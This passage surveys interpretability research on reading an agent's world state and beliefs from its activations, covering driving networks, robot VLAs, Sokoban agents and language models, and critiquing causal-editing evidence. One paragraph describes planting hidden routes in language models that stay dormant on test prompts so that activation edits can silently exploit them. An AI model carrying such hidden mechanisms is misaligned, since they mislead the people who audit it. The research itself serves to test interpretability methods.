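A car maker can train a driving network to report its estimate of the scene, instead of probing the network after training. In *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network with four outputs besides the planned path: the positions of other road users, a map of the drivable area, the state of traffic lights and stop signs, and the weather. These outputs and the planned path all use the same internal features.

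Such outputs are closer to an exposed diagnosis than a probe is, because the network is trained to make the listed facts available. But the planner uses the shared features, not the displayed outputs, so the display could be wrong while the plan is right, or the reverse. Remote Agent, by contrast, used the same entries that its operators saw.

Built-in readouts can also be inaccurate. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the built-in map of a camera-only version of TransFuser, a well-known driving network. The areas the map marked as vehicles had an IoU of 27.1% with the true areas. Training the network to imitate the features of a large pretrained vision model raised this to 33.4%. The best planner in the study had no built-in map and scored 92.3 out of 100 on a standard driving benchmark, 1.9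 points above the best earlier method. If networks drive as well or better without these outputs, manufacturers have less reason to include them, and probes may then be the only way to read a network's estimate of the world.

### Finding objects for a robot arm

Robot arms increasingly run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When a VLA misses an object, it may carry on as if it had picked the object up. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to catch such mistakes while the robot is working. The readout goes to a monitoring program rather than a person, but other researchers have built an operator display from the activations of a related model.

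The probe reads layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT, a model that divides the camera image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. The researchers average the patches' activations into a 4 × 4 grid, which preserves roughly where things are, and compress the result to 1,024 numbers. The probe, a nonlinear network with four hidden layers, then outputs a 3D position for each object and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program discards any position with a confidence below 0.5.

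The positions come in no fixed order, so the first one on the list may be a pot in one frame and a plate in the next. The program matches the new positions to the objects it is already following so that the total distance moved is as small as possible. If a position is further away than any object could have travelled since the last frame, the program treats it as a new object. This should work well for objects that are far apart, but the program could swap two objects that are closer together than the probe's typical error.

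Hand-written rules then check the grasp. When the gripper nears a tracked object, the program records the height of both. It accepts the grasp only if the fingers stop before fully closing and the gripper and object then rise together. Fully closed fingers mean the gripper is empty.

After a first failure, the program moves the arm back and lets the VLA try again. After a second failure in the same place, it draws an imaginary sphere of radius r around the spot c and defines

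h(x) = |x − c|² − r²

for a gripper at position x, so h is positive outside the sphere and zero on its surface. The program then alters the VLA's commands just enough to keep h from falling faster than a set multiple of its current value. The gripper can approach the sphere but has to slow down as it does so, and it cannot return to the point where it failed twice.

Like Livingstone, the program checks what happened against written rules about what should happen, but its estimate of what happened comes partly from a probe.

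### How well the monitor works

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO-plus, a set of simulated tasks whose conditions differ from those a model was trained under. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | With ProbeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 56.4 | 63.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9 | 40.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5 | 82.0 |
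| Lighting | 88.7 | 93.6 |
| Background | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Sensor noise | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| Layout of objects | 74.2 | 80.9 |
| Overall | 69.6 | 74.1 |

ProbeAct helped most when the robot or the camera started from an unfamiliar position. It also helped a version of the model that had already been trained on changed conditions, raising its success rate with an unfamiliar starting pose from about 28% to 32%.

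It is unclear how much of this is due to the probe. The rules about fully closed fingers and about objects dropped on the way need only the gripper's own sensor. Zhang and colleagues do not test the natural baseline, a version with these rules and no probe.

The monitor may also cause some failures. In one group of 2,591 tasks, both systems succeeded on 1,643, both failed on 724, and ProbeAct succeeded on 151 that the plain model failed. Unless some results are missing, the plain model succeeded and ProbeAct failed on the remaining 73, or about one task lost for every two gained. The paper does not discuss these 73 tasks or give a rate of false alarms.

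The probe reached an R² of 0.968 on held-out data. Layer 8 gave the best result, but it was the earliest layer tested, so an earlier one might do better. The error in centimetres depends on how widely the objects are spread. If they typically lie 30 cm from their average position, this R² implies a typical error of about 5 cm.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues measured the error directly by comparing the target's decoded position with its true position over 300 episodes with altered object layouts.

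| Episodes | Error of the probe | Distance from gripper to target when it first closed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9 cm | 23.6 cm |
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

(The paper's text gives 12.4 cm for the probe's error in failed episodes, in place of the table's 10.4.)

In the failed episodes, the gripper closed about 35 cm from the target, while the probe was off by about 10 cm. The researchers conclude that the model still represents where the object is and that the fault lies entirely in turning this into movement. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far, because the probe's error was also three times as large in failed episodes as in successful ones, so the position had become harder to read. An error of 10 cm is larger than the width of many objects a gripper can hold, and it occurs in the episodes where the monitor is needed.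 The rule for missed grasps partly avoids this problem because it depends on whether the object's height changes, so a steady error cancels out. The error does not cancel out in the rule that decides which object the gripper is approaching. For the other kinds of change, such as a moved camera, Zhang and colleagues do not report the probe's error.

The ProbeAct paper calls its method training-free. This is true of the VLA, but the probe was trained on 50,000 frames, each labelled with exact object positions from the simulator. A real kitchen has no such labels, so a builder would have to measure the positions with extra cameras or markers, or train the probe in simulation and hope that it works in the real kitchen. ProbeAct has not yet run on a real robot.

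## Does the agent act on the state the probe reads?

A fact can be readable from a network's activations and still have no influence on its actions. Suppose two numbers in a driving network, a and b, both rise when a cyclist is on the left, and the later layers compute the steering angle from a and ignore b. A probe that reads b would detect the cyclist, but altering b would not change the steering angle. Values like b can persist because ordinary training does not force a network to discard information it does not need.

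Edits like those on the Othello and driving networks can show whether a network uses a decoded fact. The simplest kind adds the probe's weights w for a label such as "cyclist on the left", multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αw

This raises the probe's score for that label by α|w|². If the network uses the information, the car should now steer as it does when a cyclist really is there. Editing b alone would change the readout but not the steering.

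A large edit in almost any direction can disturb a network, so the researcher repeats the edit with random directions of the same length. The result supports the probe only if the probe's direction produces the predicted action much more often than the random ones do. In a variant called *activation patching*, the researcher copies activations from a run in a different situation instead of adding a direction.

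Experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban are a harder test than those on Othello and driving, because the edited agent had to keep playing until it solved the level.

### Steering a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and can never pull a box. A box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck there, and the level is lost. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in simulator to try out moves. The agent's recurrent network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board that holds 32 numbers for every square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move.

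The researchers fitted linear probes to predict the direction of the agent's next move onto each square and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. A probe reads only the 32 numbers stored at its square, so it needs just 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board, and their predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes, the decoded routes became more accurate.

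To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction where the long route begins. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent.

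| Edited layer | Walking, probe | Walking, random | Pushing, probe | Pushing, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely. In the walking test at layer 1, the five random probes averaged 33.7% with a standard deviation of 32.7 points, so at least one must have worked in nearly half of the levels. Any large change to the activations at the squares of the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. The pushing test at layer 3 is the most convincing result, because the random probes almost never worked there.

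A handmade level with two routes is an easy place to redirect an agent. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on difficult levels with a network of the same design. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's score to a chosen value α,

h′ = h + w · max(0, α − w · h) / |w|²

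and set the scores for the other directions to zero. The table compares how well each probe predicts the future with how often editing along it changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 (%) | Edits that worked (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
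| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best-case measure counts a success if the edit could send the box or agent in at least one alternative direction. Taufeeque and colleagues added it because the agent resisted edits that would have trapped a box against a wall. Even by this measure, edits using the probe for the next box had little effect, although the probe predicted well. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to whether editing with it will change the agent's behavior.

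The agent may use this information despite the low figures. Editing one square leaves contradictory information about the route in the others, and an edit strong enough to override it can make the agent move at random. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

### Reading the plan without probes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that this network can be read without a probe. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 of them "path channels". In a typical path channel, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right.

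They then erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 cut the share by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not due to the number of channels.

Edits to the channels also worked better than edits along the probes. Changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. For the agent's own moves, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues explain that the agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, which may also be why the corresponding probe did so badly on the difficult levels. They found similar channels in four other networks trained from different random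 starting points. An operator could in principle read such a plan directly from the memory, but someone first had to label the channels, and 21 of them could not be labelled.

These studies decode a plan rather than a world state. The correct answer for each square depends on what the agent does later, so it isn't known until the episode ends. The current positions of the boxes are in the agent's input. An operator can learn from a decoded plan that a robot is about to turn left, but not whether it is turning because it has detected an obstacle. Deep Space 1's operators received both the steps of the plan and the diagnosis.

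The channel study traces part of the link between the agent's estimate of the state and its plan. Eight channels mainly encode the locations of targets, boxes or the agent. When a planned route reaches a target, the target channels contribute negative values to the path channels, which stops the route from continuing past the target. However, the erasure experiment provides little evidence on whether the agent needs these location channels, because the network could refill them immediately from the current board.

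### Instructions that a robot can ignore

A robot's instruction is easy to decode from its activations, but the robot's behavior does not always depend on the instruction. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five VLAs. They kept the scene the same and varied the instruction, for example by leaving it empty, negating it or naming the wrong object. Linear probes on late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model.

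The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks completed by four of the models. In the object tasks, the scene largely determines what to do, whereas in the goal tasks the same scene allows several jobs.

| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, no instruction | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
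| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction in the object tasks but almost always failed without it in the goal tasks. The fifth model, SmolVLA, completed 89.2% of object tasks with the instruction and none without it. On a different set of easy tasks, another version of SmolVLA scored 85% with the instruction and 82% without. Whether a model uses the instruction therefore depends on the task and the model's training.

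Grant, Zhao and Wang concluded in an earlier abstract covering three models that the language pathway is "read but not used". The larger study does not support so general a claim. Its statement that behaviour is largely invariant to the prompt is also too strong, because many of these models failed without a prompt.

An agent can also use an instruction without obeying its meaning. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. An operator who saw a display correctly reporting "negated instruction" would have wrongly expected the robot not to do the task.

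Editing the activations gave better evidence that the models can use the goal. When the models had no instruction, edits at the instruction's position restored the choice of goal in four of the five models, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

Grant, Zhao and Wang also recorded activations during one task and copied them into the robot's network, step by step, during another. On a real robot arm running π0.5, this made the arm perform the recorded task in all 26 trials for one ordering of the two tasks and in 18 of 26 when the tasks were swapped. The arm did so in none of 49 trials without the copied activations, and in one of 48 with random vectors of equal size. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

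They conclude that the activations contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates and no general idea of the task. But they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer component at every step. An edit this close to the output nearly amounts to replaying the recorded movements, and current camera information had little chance to correct them. Without the edit, the same arm reached for the object in its new place.

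### Past frames that repeat the present

*Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested whether a robot that receives several camera frames remembers what it saw a moment ago. The tests used Octo, which receives the current frame and the previous one, and CronusVLA, which stores a summary of each earlier frame.

In the smaller of two Octo models, a linear probe predicted the previous scene from the activations with an R² of up to 0.398, mainly because consecutive frames look much alike. When Liao and Cao subtracted what the current frame could predict about the previous scene and probed for the remainder, the best R² across 81 versions of the probe was 0.019. For CronusVLA, it was slightly below zero.

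They then replaced the activations for the previous frame with those from an unrelated episode and measured how much Octo's chosen action changed, after subtracting random variation. They did this both with the current frame intact and with it blacked out.

| Layer | Shift in action, current frame intact | Shift in action, current frame black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 |
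| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Blacking out the current frame made Octo rely more on the past, but blurring it or hiding part of it made no significant difference. Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses the past only as a fallback when it can see almost nothing. Their table suggests only that the blackout increased an existing influence, because replacing the past at an early layer shifted the action considerably even when the current frame was intact.

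The later rows show that the effect of an edit depends on the layer where it is made. The previous frame was still readable in the last layer, with an R² above 0.30, but changing it there had no effect. The part of the network that produces the action had apparently already received the information it uses by the middle layers. Editing only layer 8 would have suggested that Octo barely uses the previous frame.

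In CronusVLA, by contrast, the stored history influenced the action in normal conditions (0.0498) and did so less when the current frame was black (0.0357). Copying in another episode's history also moved the action towards that episode's action, which did not happen reliably in Octo. No robot moved in these tests, and only 3 of the 250 pairs of frames contained a natural loss of view, so the tests do not show how either model would handle an object passing out of sight during a task.

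### Changing the scene instead of the activations

A researcher can also edit the agent's input. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. During training, one network chose the actions and another, the critic, predicted total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The researchers changed one item in a scene and watched the critic's prediction.

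Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 scenes from just before the agent collected a diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The critic's prediction was highest for the version with both in 95.6% of scenes, compared with 25% if the ranking were random. If the critic had only learned that diamonds go with reward, adding a diamond would raise its prediction whether or not the agent had the pickaxe.

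For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. In 99.3% of cases, the critic predicted more reward for a ripe plant than for an unripe one, which the agent cannot yet eat. In 82% of cases for water and 83% for food, having it nearby raised the prediction most when the agent was both unhealthy and short of it.

The method also showed that the critic uses the agent's possessions as a shortcut for estimating how much reward is left to earn. Each achievement brings its full reward only once, and the critic has no memory of earlier achievements. In 89.1% of game pairs, giving the agent the possessions it had late in a game lowered the critic's prediction in both early and late scenes. The shortcut can lead to errors. For example, the critic tends to give a scene with stone a lower value when the agent has the wooden pickaxe needed to collect it.

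An edited scene may be unusual, but it is still a valid input, so this method does not force the network's activations into an arbitrary state. However, it measures only the critic's predictions. The critic helps train the agent but does not choose its actions, so these results do not show that the agent acts on the same knowledge. Recording how each edit changed the agent's action probabilities would have tested that directly.

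One result suggests a link between the critic's prediction and the agent's behaviour. The agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava, and the critic predicted a negative total reward just before 72% of those deaths. Dying in lava carried no penalty, but losing health did. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the habit disappeared. This shows that the reward affected the habit, but the agent could have learned it without using anything like the critic's prediction.

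### Can an edit create the behaviour it seems to find?

Adding a direction to a network's activations may produce a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. The edit might then change the action through a route the network does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such activations after several common kinds of edit.

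They also built a small example, a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B with three hidden units. Inputs of class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, and no natural input activates unit 3. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B input leaves units 1 and 2 at zero but raises unit 3 to 0.5, which is enough to change the answer to A. Because the edit works through unit 3, its success doesn't show how the network recognises natural inputs of class A.

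An unnatural edit doesn't mislead in this way if its unusual part lies in directions that later layers ignore, because that part then has no effect on the result. Grant, Han and colleagues add that the harm depends on the claim being made. Someone who only wants to steer a network may not care how the edit produces its effect, but an operator who wants to know why the network acted needs to care.

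Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related problem with patching along a single direction. Suppose that unit 1 copies the input but affects nothing, unit 2 is always zero but would affect the output, and unit 3 copies the input and normally produces the output. If the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 5, as it would be for a real input of 5, even though unit 3 hasn't changed. The paper suggests checking for this by removing the part of the direction that affects nothing and seeing whether the patch still works.

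In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that sensible explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion, and that the cases seen in practice came from how the directions were trained and tested.

A large experiment on language models gives each side some support. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes that stayed inactive on every test prompt, and trained directions for editing activations to change the model's choice of pronoun. When the routes produced abnormal activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of the successful edits relied on them. These edits were often closer to natural activations than genuine edits were, so keeping an edit small or ordinary-looking does not prevent it from using a hidden route.

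In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended on abnormal activity in individual units. This is only partly reassuring, because the test detected at most 2.6% of planted successes in which each unit stayed within its normal range but the combination was unusual. When Liu and Chen barred the search from using the most obvious directions, the test also flagged about 30% of successes on one task in one unmodified model.

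A direction's effect also depends on how a researcher finds it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined directions trained to change a language model's output. In one small model, copying a single learned direction from another run moved the output three times as far as copying the entire state, which includes that direction. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the natural effect instead of rewarding a larger one. An unusually strong effect is therefore not stronger evidence, and copying the entire state is a useful reference for how large the effect should be.

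The Sokoban results hold up fairly well against this objection. The researchers trained the probes to predict moves, not to change them, so training did not favor a hidden route. But in the 2024 study they chose the strength of the edits by their effect, which brings back a little of the problem. Solving a level by the long route also takes a series of sensible moves, which an agent in a badly disordered state would be unlikely to make. The later finding that individual channels carry the plan makes a hidden route even less likely.

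### What an operator may infer

Suppose engineers have tested a "cyclist ahead" readout in a driving network. Pushing the activations towards "cyclist" makes the car brake, pushing them away makes it drive on, and pushing them in several random directions has neither effect. An operator may then infer that the information the probe reads can affect braking in conditions like those tested. If the car drives towards a cyclist while the display shows a clear road, a mistaken state estimate is a plausible cause.

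The decoded state is still only a suspected cause of the action, because the network may have other routes to the same action. It may also use the decoded fact in one situation and ignore it in another, as the VLAs did with their instructions. The success rate of the edits matters too. In Sokoban, about one in five box-pushing edits failed to produce the intended solution, even at the best layer and in levels built for the purpose.

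A failed edit is harder to interpret. The engineers may have chosen too late a layer, changed too little of the information the network uses, or made the edit too strong. They can try other layers and strengths, and change the scene itself to see whether the readout and the action change together. If the car still brakes for real cyclists but never for cyclists edited into its activations, the operator should not offer that readout as the reason the car braked.

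## When the agent is mistaken, does the readout show its mistake?

Suppose a cyclist passes behind a parked van and stops there, but a driving network estimates that the cyclist kept riding. The network drives as if the space behind the van were clear, and an operator wants to know why. A readout explains the error only if it shows the cyclist's position as the network wrongly estimated it. But a probe trained to predict the cyclist's true position may use any clue in the activations that the cyclist stopped, such as a wheel visible under the van, even if the network's later layers ignore that clue. The readout would then correctly show the cyclist behind the van, and the operator still wouldn't know why the network drove as it did.

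Such a readout has accuracy without fidelity, and a researcher cannot detect this from its score on ordinary episodes. Suppose the network's estimate and the readout are each right 98% of the time. If they make the same errors at the same moments, the readout shows all of the network's mistakes. If they never err at the same moment, the readout shows none of those mistakes, yet the two still agree 96% of the time. The readout gets the same score in both cases because the researcher has compared it only with the world. To tell the cases apart, the researcher needs moments when the agent is wrong and separate evidence of what it estimated at those moments.

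*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats accuracy as only one of four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. The others are coherence (the probabilities are consistent with each other), uniformity (the same representation works across topics) and use (the model's behaviour depends on it).

Accurate readouts do miss mistakes in practice. When Balogh and Jelasity's best-trained chess networks made an illegal move, the move was seldom legal on the decoded board. For networks trained on only 500,000 games, 26% to 58% of illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. These weaker networks may have represented the board incorrectly more often. But their probes may also have been less accurate, and random errors in the decoded board will make some illegal moves look legal.

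*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models that had to recall which items in a text went together. When the probe and the model disagreed, the probe was right often enough that pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models. A readout like this is valuable for catching errors, but it would mislead an operator who assumed the model had based its answer on what the probe read.

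### How sure should the agent be?

In some simple tasks a researcher can calculate exactly what the agent should believe, given what it has observed. The calculation uses Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the present probability of state s, and O(o | s) is the probability of observing o in that state, the new probability is

b′(s) = O(o | s) b(s) / Σ O(o | s′) b(s′), summed over all states s′

In the Tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. At each step the agent can open a door or listen for the tiger. Suppose that listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time and that the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is. One "left" signal raises the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.85. A second raises it to

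0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the treasure is worth 10 points, the tiger −100 and listening −1. The table combines those rewards with the 85% signal.

| Signals heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Average reward for opening the right-hand door |
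|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45.0 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, left, right | 0.85 | −6.5 |

A display that showed only the more likely side would look the same in the last three rows, even though opening the door is worthwhile in only one of them.

When the state can change by itself, the agent must also allow for that before it uses the next observation:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over all states s

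Here T is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. If the tiger has a 10% chance of changing sides at each step, the 0.97 falls to 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.88, before the next signal. Livingstone's update had the same two steps, but used sets of states instead of probabilities.

Would a probe return 0.97 after two "left" signals, or plain certainty? If it reports only the likeliest label, the operator sees certainty. If it reports probabilities, the usual training favours 0.97. The tiger is on the left in 97% of the moments that follow two such signals, and the training penalty

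−0.97 log p − 0.03 log(1 − p)

is smallest when the probe's output p is 0.97. The probe needs only activations from which it can tell that both signals occurred.

For the same reason, a probe output of 0.97 does not prove that the agent is 97% sure. Suppose an agent ignores the second signal when it chooses an action, but its activations still contain a trace of that signal. The probe returns 0.97, the agent behaves as if the figure were 0.85, and the operator cannot see why the agent keeps listening.

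An agent can write down a belief without it affecting what the agent does. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) tested language-model agents on the Tiger task. An agent that kept a running belief in words behaved exactly like one that kept none. An agent that received the exact probability from a separate program listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 95% of games. That program's output resembles an exposed diagnosis because an operator could see the same figure the agent receives.

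### Hidden states and exact beliefs

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, compared exact beliefs with the memories of recurrent agents. Instead of fitting a probe, they estimated the mutual information between the memory h and the belief b, which is the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other:

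I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) log₂ [p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b))]

In one task, the agent learns at the start of a corridor whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and must remember this for 50 steps. A memory that fully determined the belief would share 6.67 bits of information with it. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent below 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

The correct belief in this corridor is always certain, so the result is more about memory than uncertainty. In a second version, the agent moved in a random direction at 30% of steps. Agents whose memories shared more information with the correct belief still tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.55, and the best had at least 4.5 bits of shared information.

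Training also reduced the information about added quantities that were irrelevant to the reward. An operator may therefore get a good readout of what the agent needs for its task but a poor one of everything else.

A network can get a high figure without calculating the belief. One that stored every observation and action would get the maximum, because together they determine the belief. In a task with two slot machines, Kuo and colleagues found that a decoder recovered the exact belief with low error from the recurrent layer of an untrained network, whose random weights had preserved the history.

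Kuo and colleagues therefore ran the test in reverse, training a second network to predict the agent's activations from the exact belief. If the activations contain the belief and little else, each should be predictable from the other. Agents trained on reward alone played almost optimally in most tasks, but their activations were hard to predict from the belief. The predictions were much better for agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward, at least in the narrow layer that fed their policy. In the hardest Tiger task, where signals were right 70% of the time and the tiger could move, only these agents came close to the best possible score.

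The reverse test may be stricter than an operator needs. An agent that stored the correct belief and also counted the remaining steps would do worse on the test, even though its belief was perfectly readable.

*When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) proposes a different check, testing whether a probe can still recover the original observations. The signals "left, left, right" and "left, right, left" lead to the same belief, so a network that keeps only the belief does not need to preserve their order. If a probe can recover both the belief and the order, the probe may have calculated the belief from the observations.

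### Belief states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in artificial sequences. Each sequence came from a process with a few hidden states, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every hidden state after each symbol. They then fitted a linear probe from the activations to this full set of probabilities (the belief state), whereas most probes are fitted to the true state alone.

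For a process with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the exact beliefs form a fractal. The linear map recovered this fractal from 64 activations, even when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the decoded points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

A second process had 36 distinct belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between decoded beliefs matched the distances between exact beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. So the network kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next symbol. But the beliefs could be decoded only from all the layers together, and a probe on the last layer alone would have missed some of them.

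*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends this work to games with chance and hidden information, and gives a reason to expect linear probes to work. The probability of the next observation is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the hidden states, so representing beliefs in that form can help a network predict observations. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) finds similar patterns in off-the-shelf language models. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) repeats the shuffling test on such models and notes that scores behave differently on sequences of only four symbols, which produce few distinct beliefs.

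These experiments are good evidence that networks can represent uncertainty, but weaker evidence about whether a readout shows their mistakes. Fitting a probe to exact beliefs creates the same bias as fitting it to the truth, because the fitting picks out whatever in the activations comes closest to the correct answer. If the network is overconfident, the probe may correct for that.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) allows a rough check. It studies language models that recommend flights while learning a user's preferences, and compares both their decoded beliefs and their choices with those of an exact Bayesian assistant. If the models based their choices on the decoded beliefs, larger errors in the beliefs should go with larger errors in the choices, but there was no significant relationship. As the paper notes, this does not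 prove that beliefs are irrelevant to the choices, but it does mean that the decoded errors were no guide to the models' behaviour.

### A language model's map of a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to explain an agent's mistakes using the map decoded from its activations. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. It receives a text drawing of a square grid that shows walls, a goal and its own position. It then reasons in words before choosing a move.

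The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began. A probe takes these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts whether the cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Running it on every cell produces a map. The nonlinear probe did far better than the linear one, and its highest accuracy was 75.7% of cells, on 11 × 11 grids.

The maps are blurred. The probe found 72% to 100% of agent positions and 83% to 99% of goals, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring cells. When the researchers kept only the most likely cell for each, that cell was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on 15 × 15 grids. The probe identified walls poorly. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, so it also matters when an operator reads the map.

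The researchers next worked out the best moves on the decoded map and on the true grid, and compared the agent's moves with both. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Grid | Moves that were optimal in the true grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Share of suboptimal moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
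| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were right on the decoded map. The share was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in the densest mazes. The researchers conclude that inaccurate internal maps account for a substantial fraction of the agent's failures.

That conclusion is plausible, but the figures support it less than they seem to. In an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are optimal, so many of the agent's mistaken moves would look optimal even on a map whose errors were unrelated to the agent's. The 88.4% is probably well above chance, but the 37.4% may not be.

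At every grid size, the agent's moves also fitted the true grid at least slightly better than the decoded map. If the agent acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better. When a move looked wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right on the true grid, in 86.6% of cases on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest. An operator who saw such a conflict would therefore more often be seeing an error in the readout than an error by the agent.

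The researchers suggest that the agent plans with several possible positions in mind, because they found that more of its moves were optimal when they considered the 3, 5 or 10 most likely cells for the agent and goal. But adding candidates makes more moves count as optimal whatever the agent believes, so this result needs a comparison with randomly chosen nearby cells.

The editing experiments did not establish a link either. In 456 attempts, copying activations at a single layer from a grid with the agent or goal elsewhere never changed the chosen move. Copying all layers at once did change it, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The model can access the text of the grid again while it reasons, so it may not use the blurred map at the end of the prompt.

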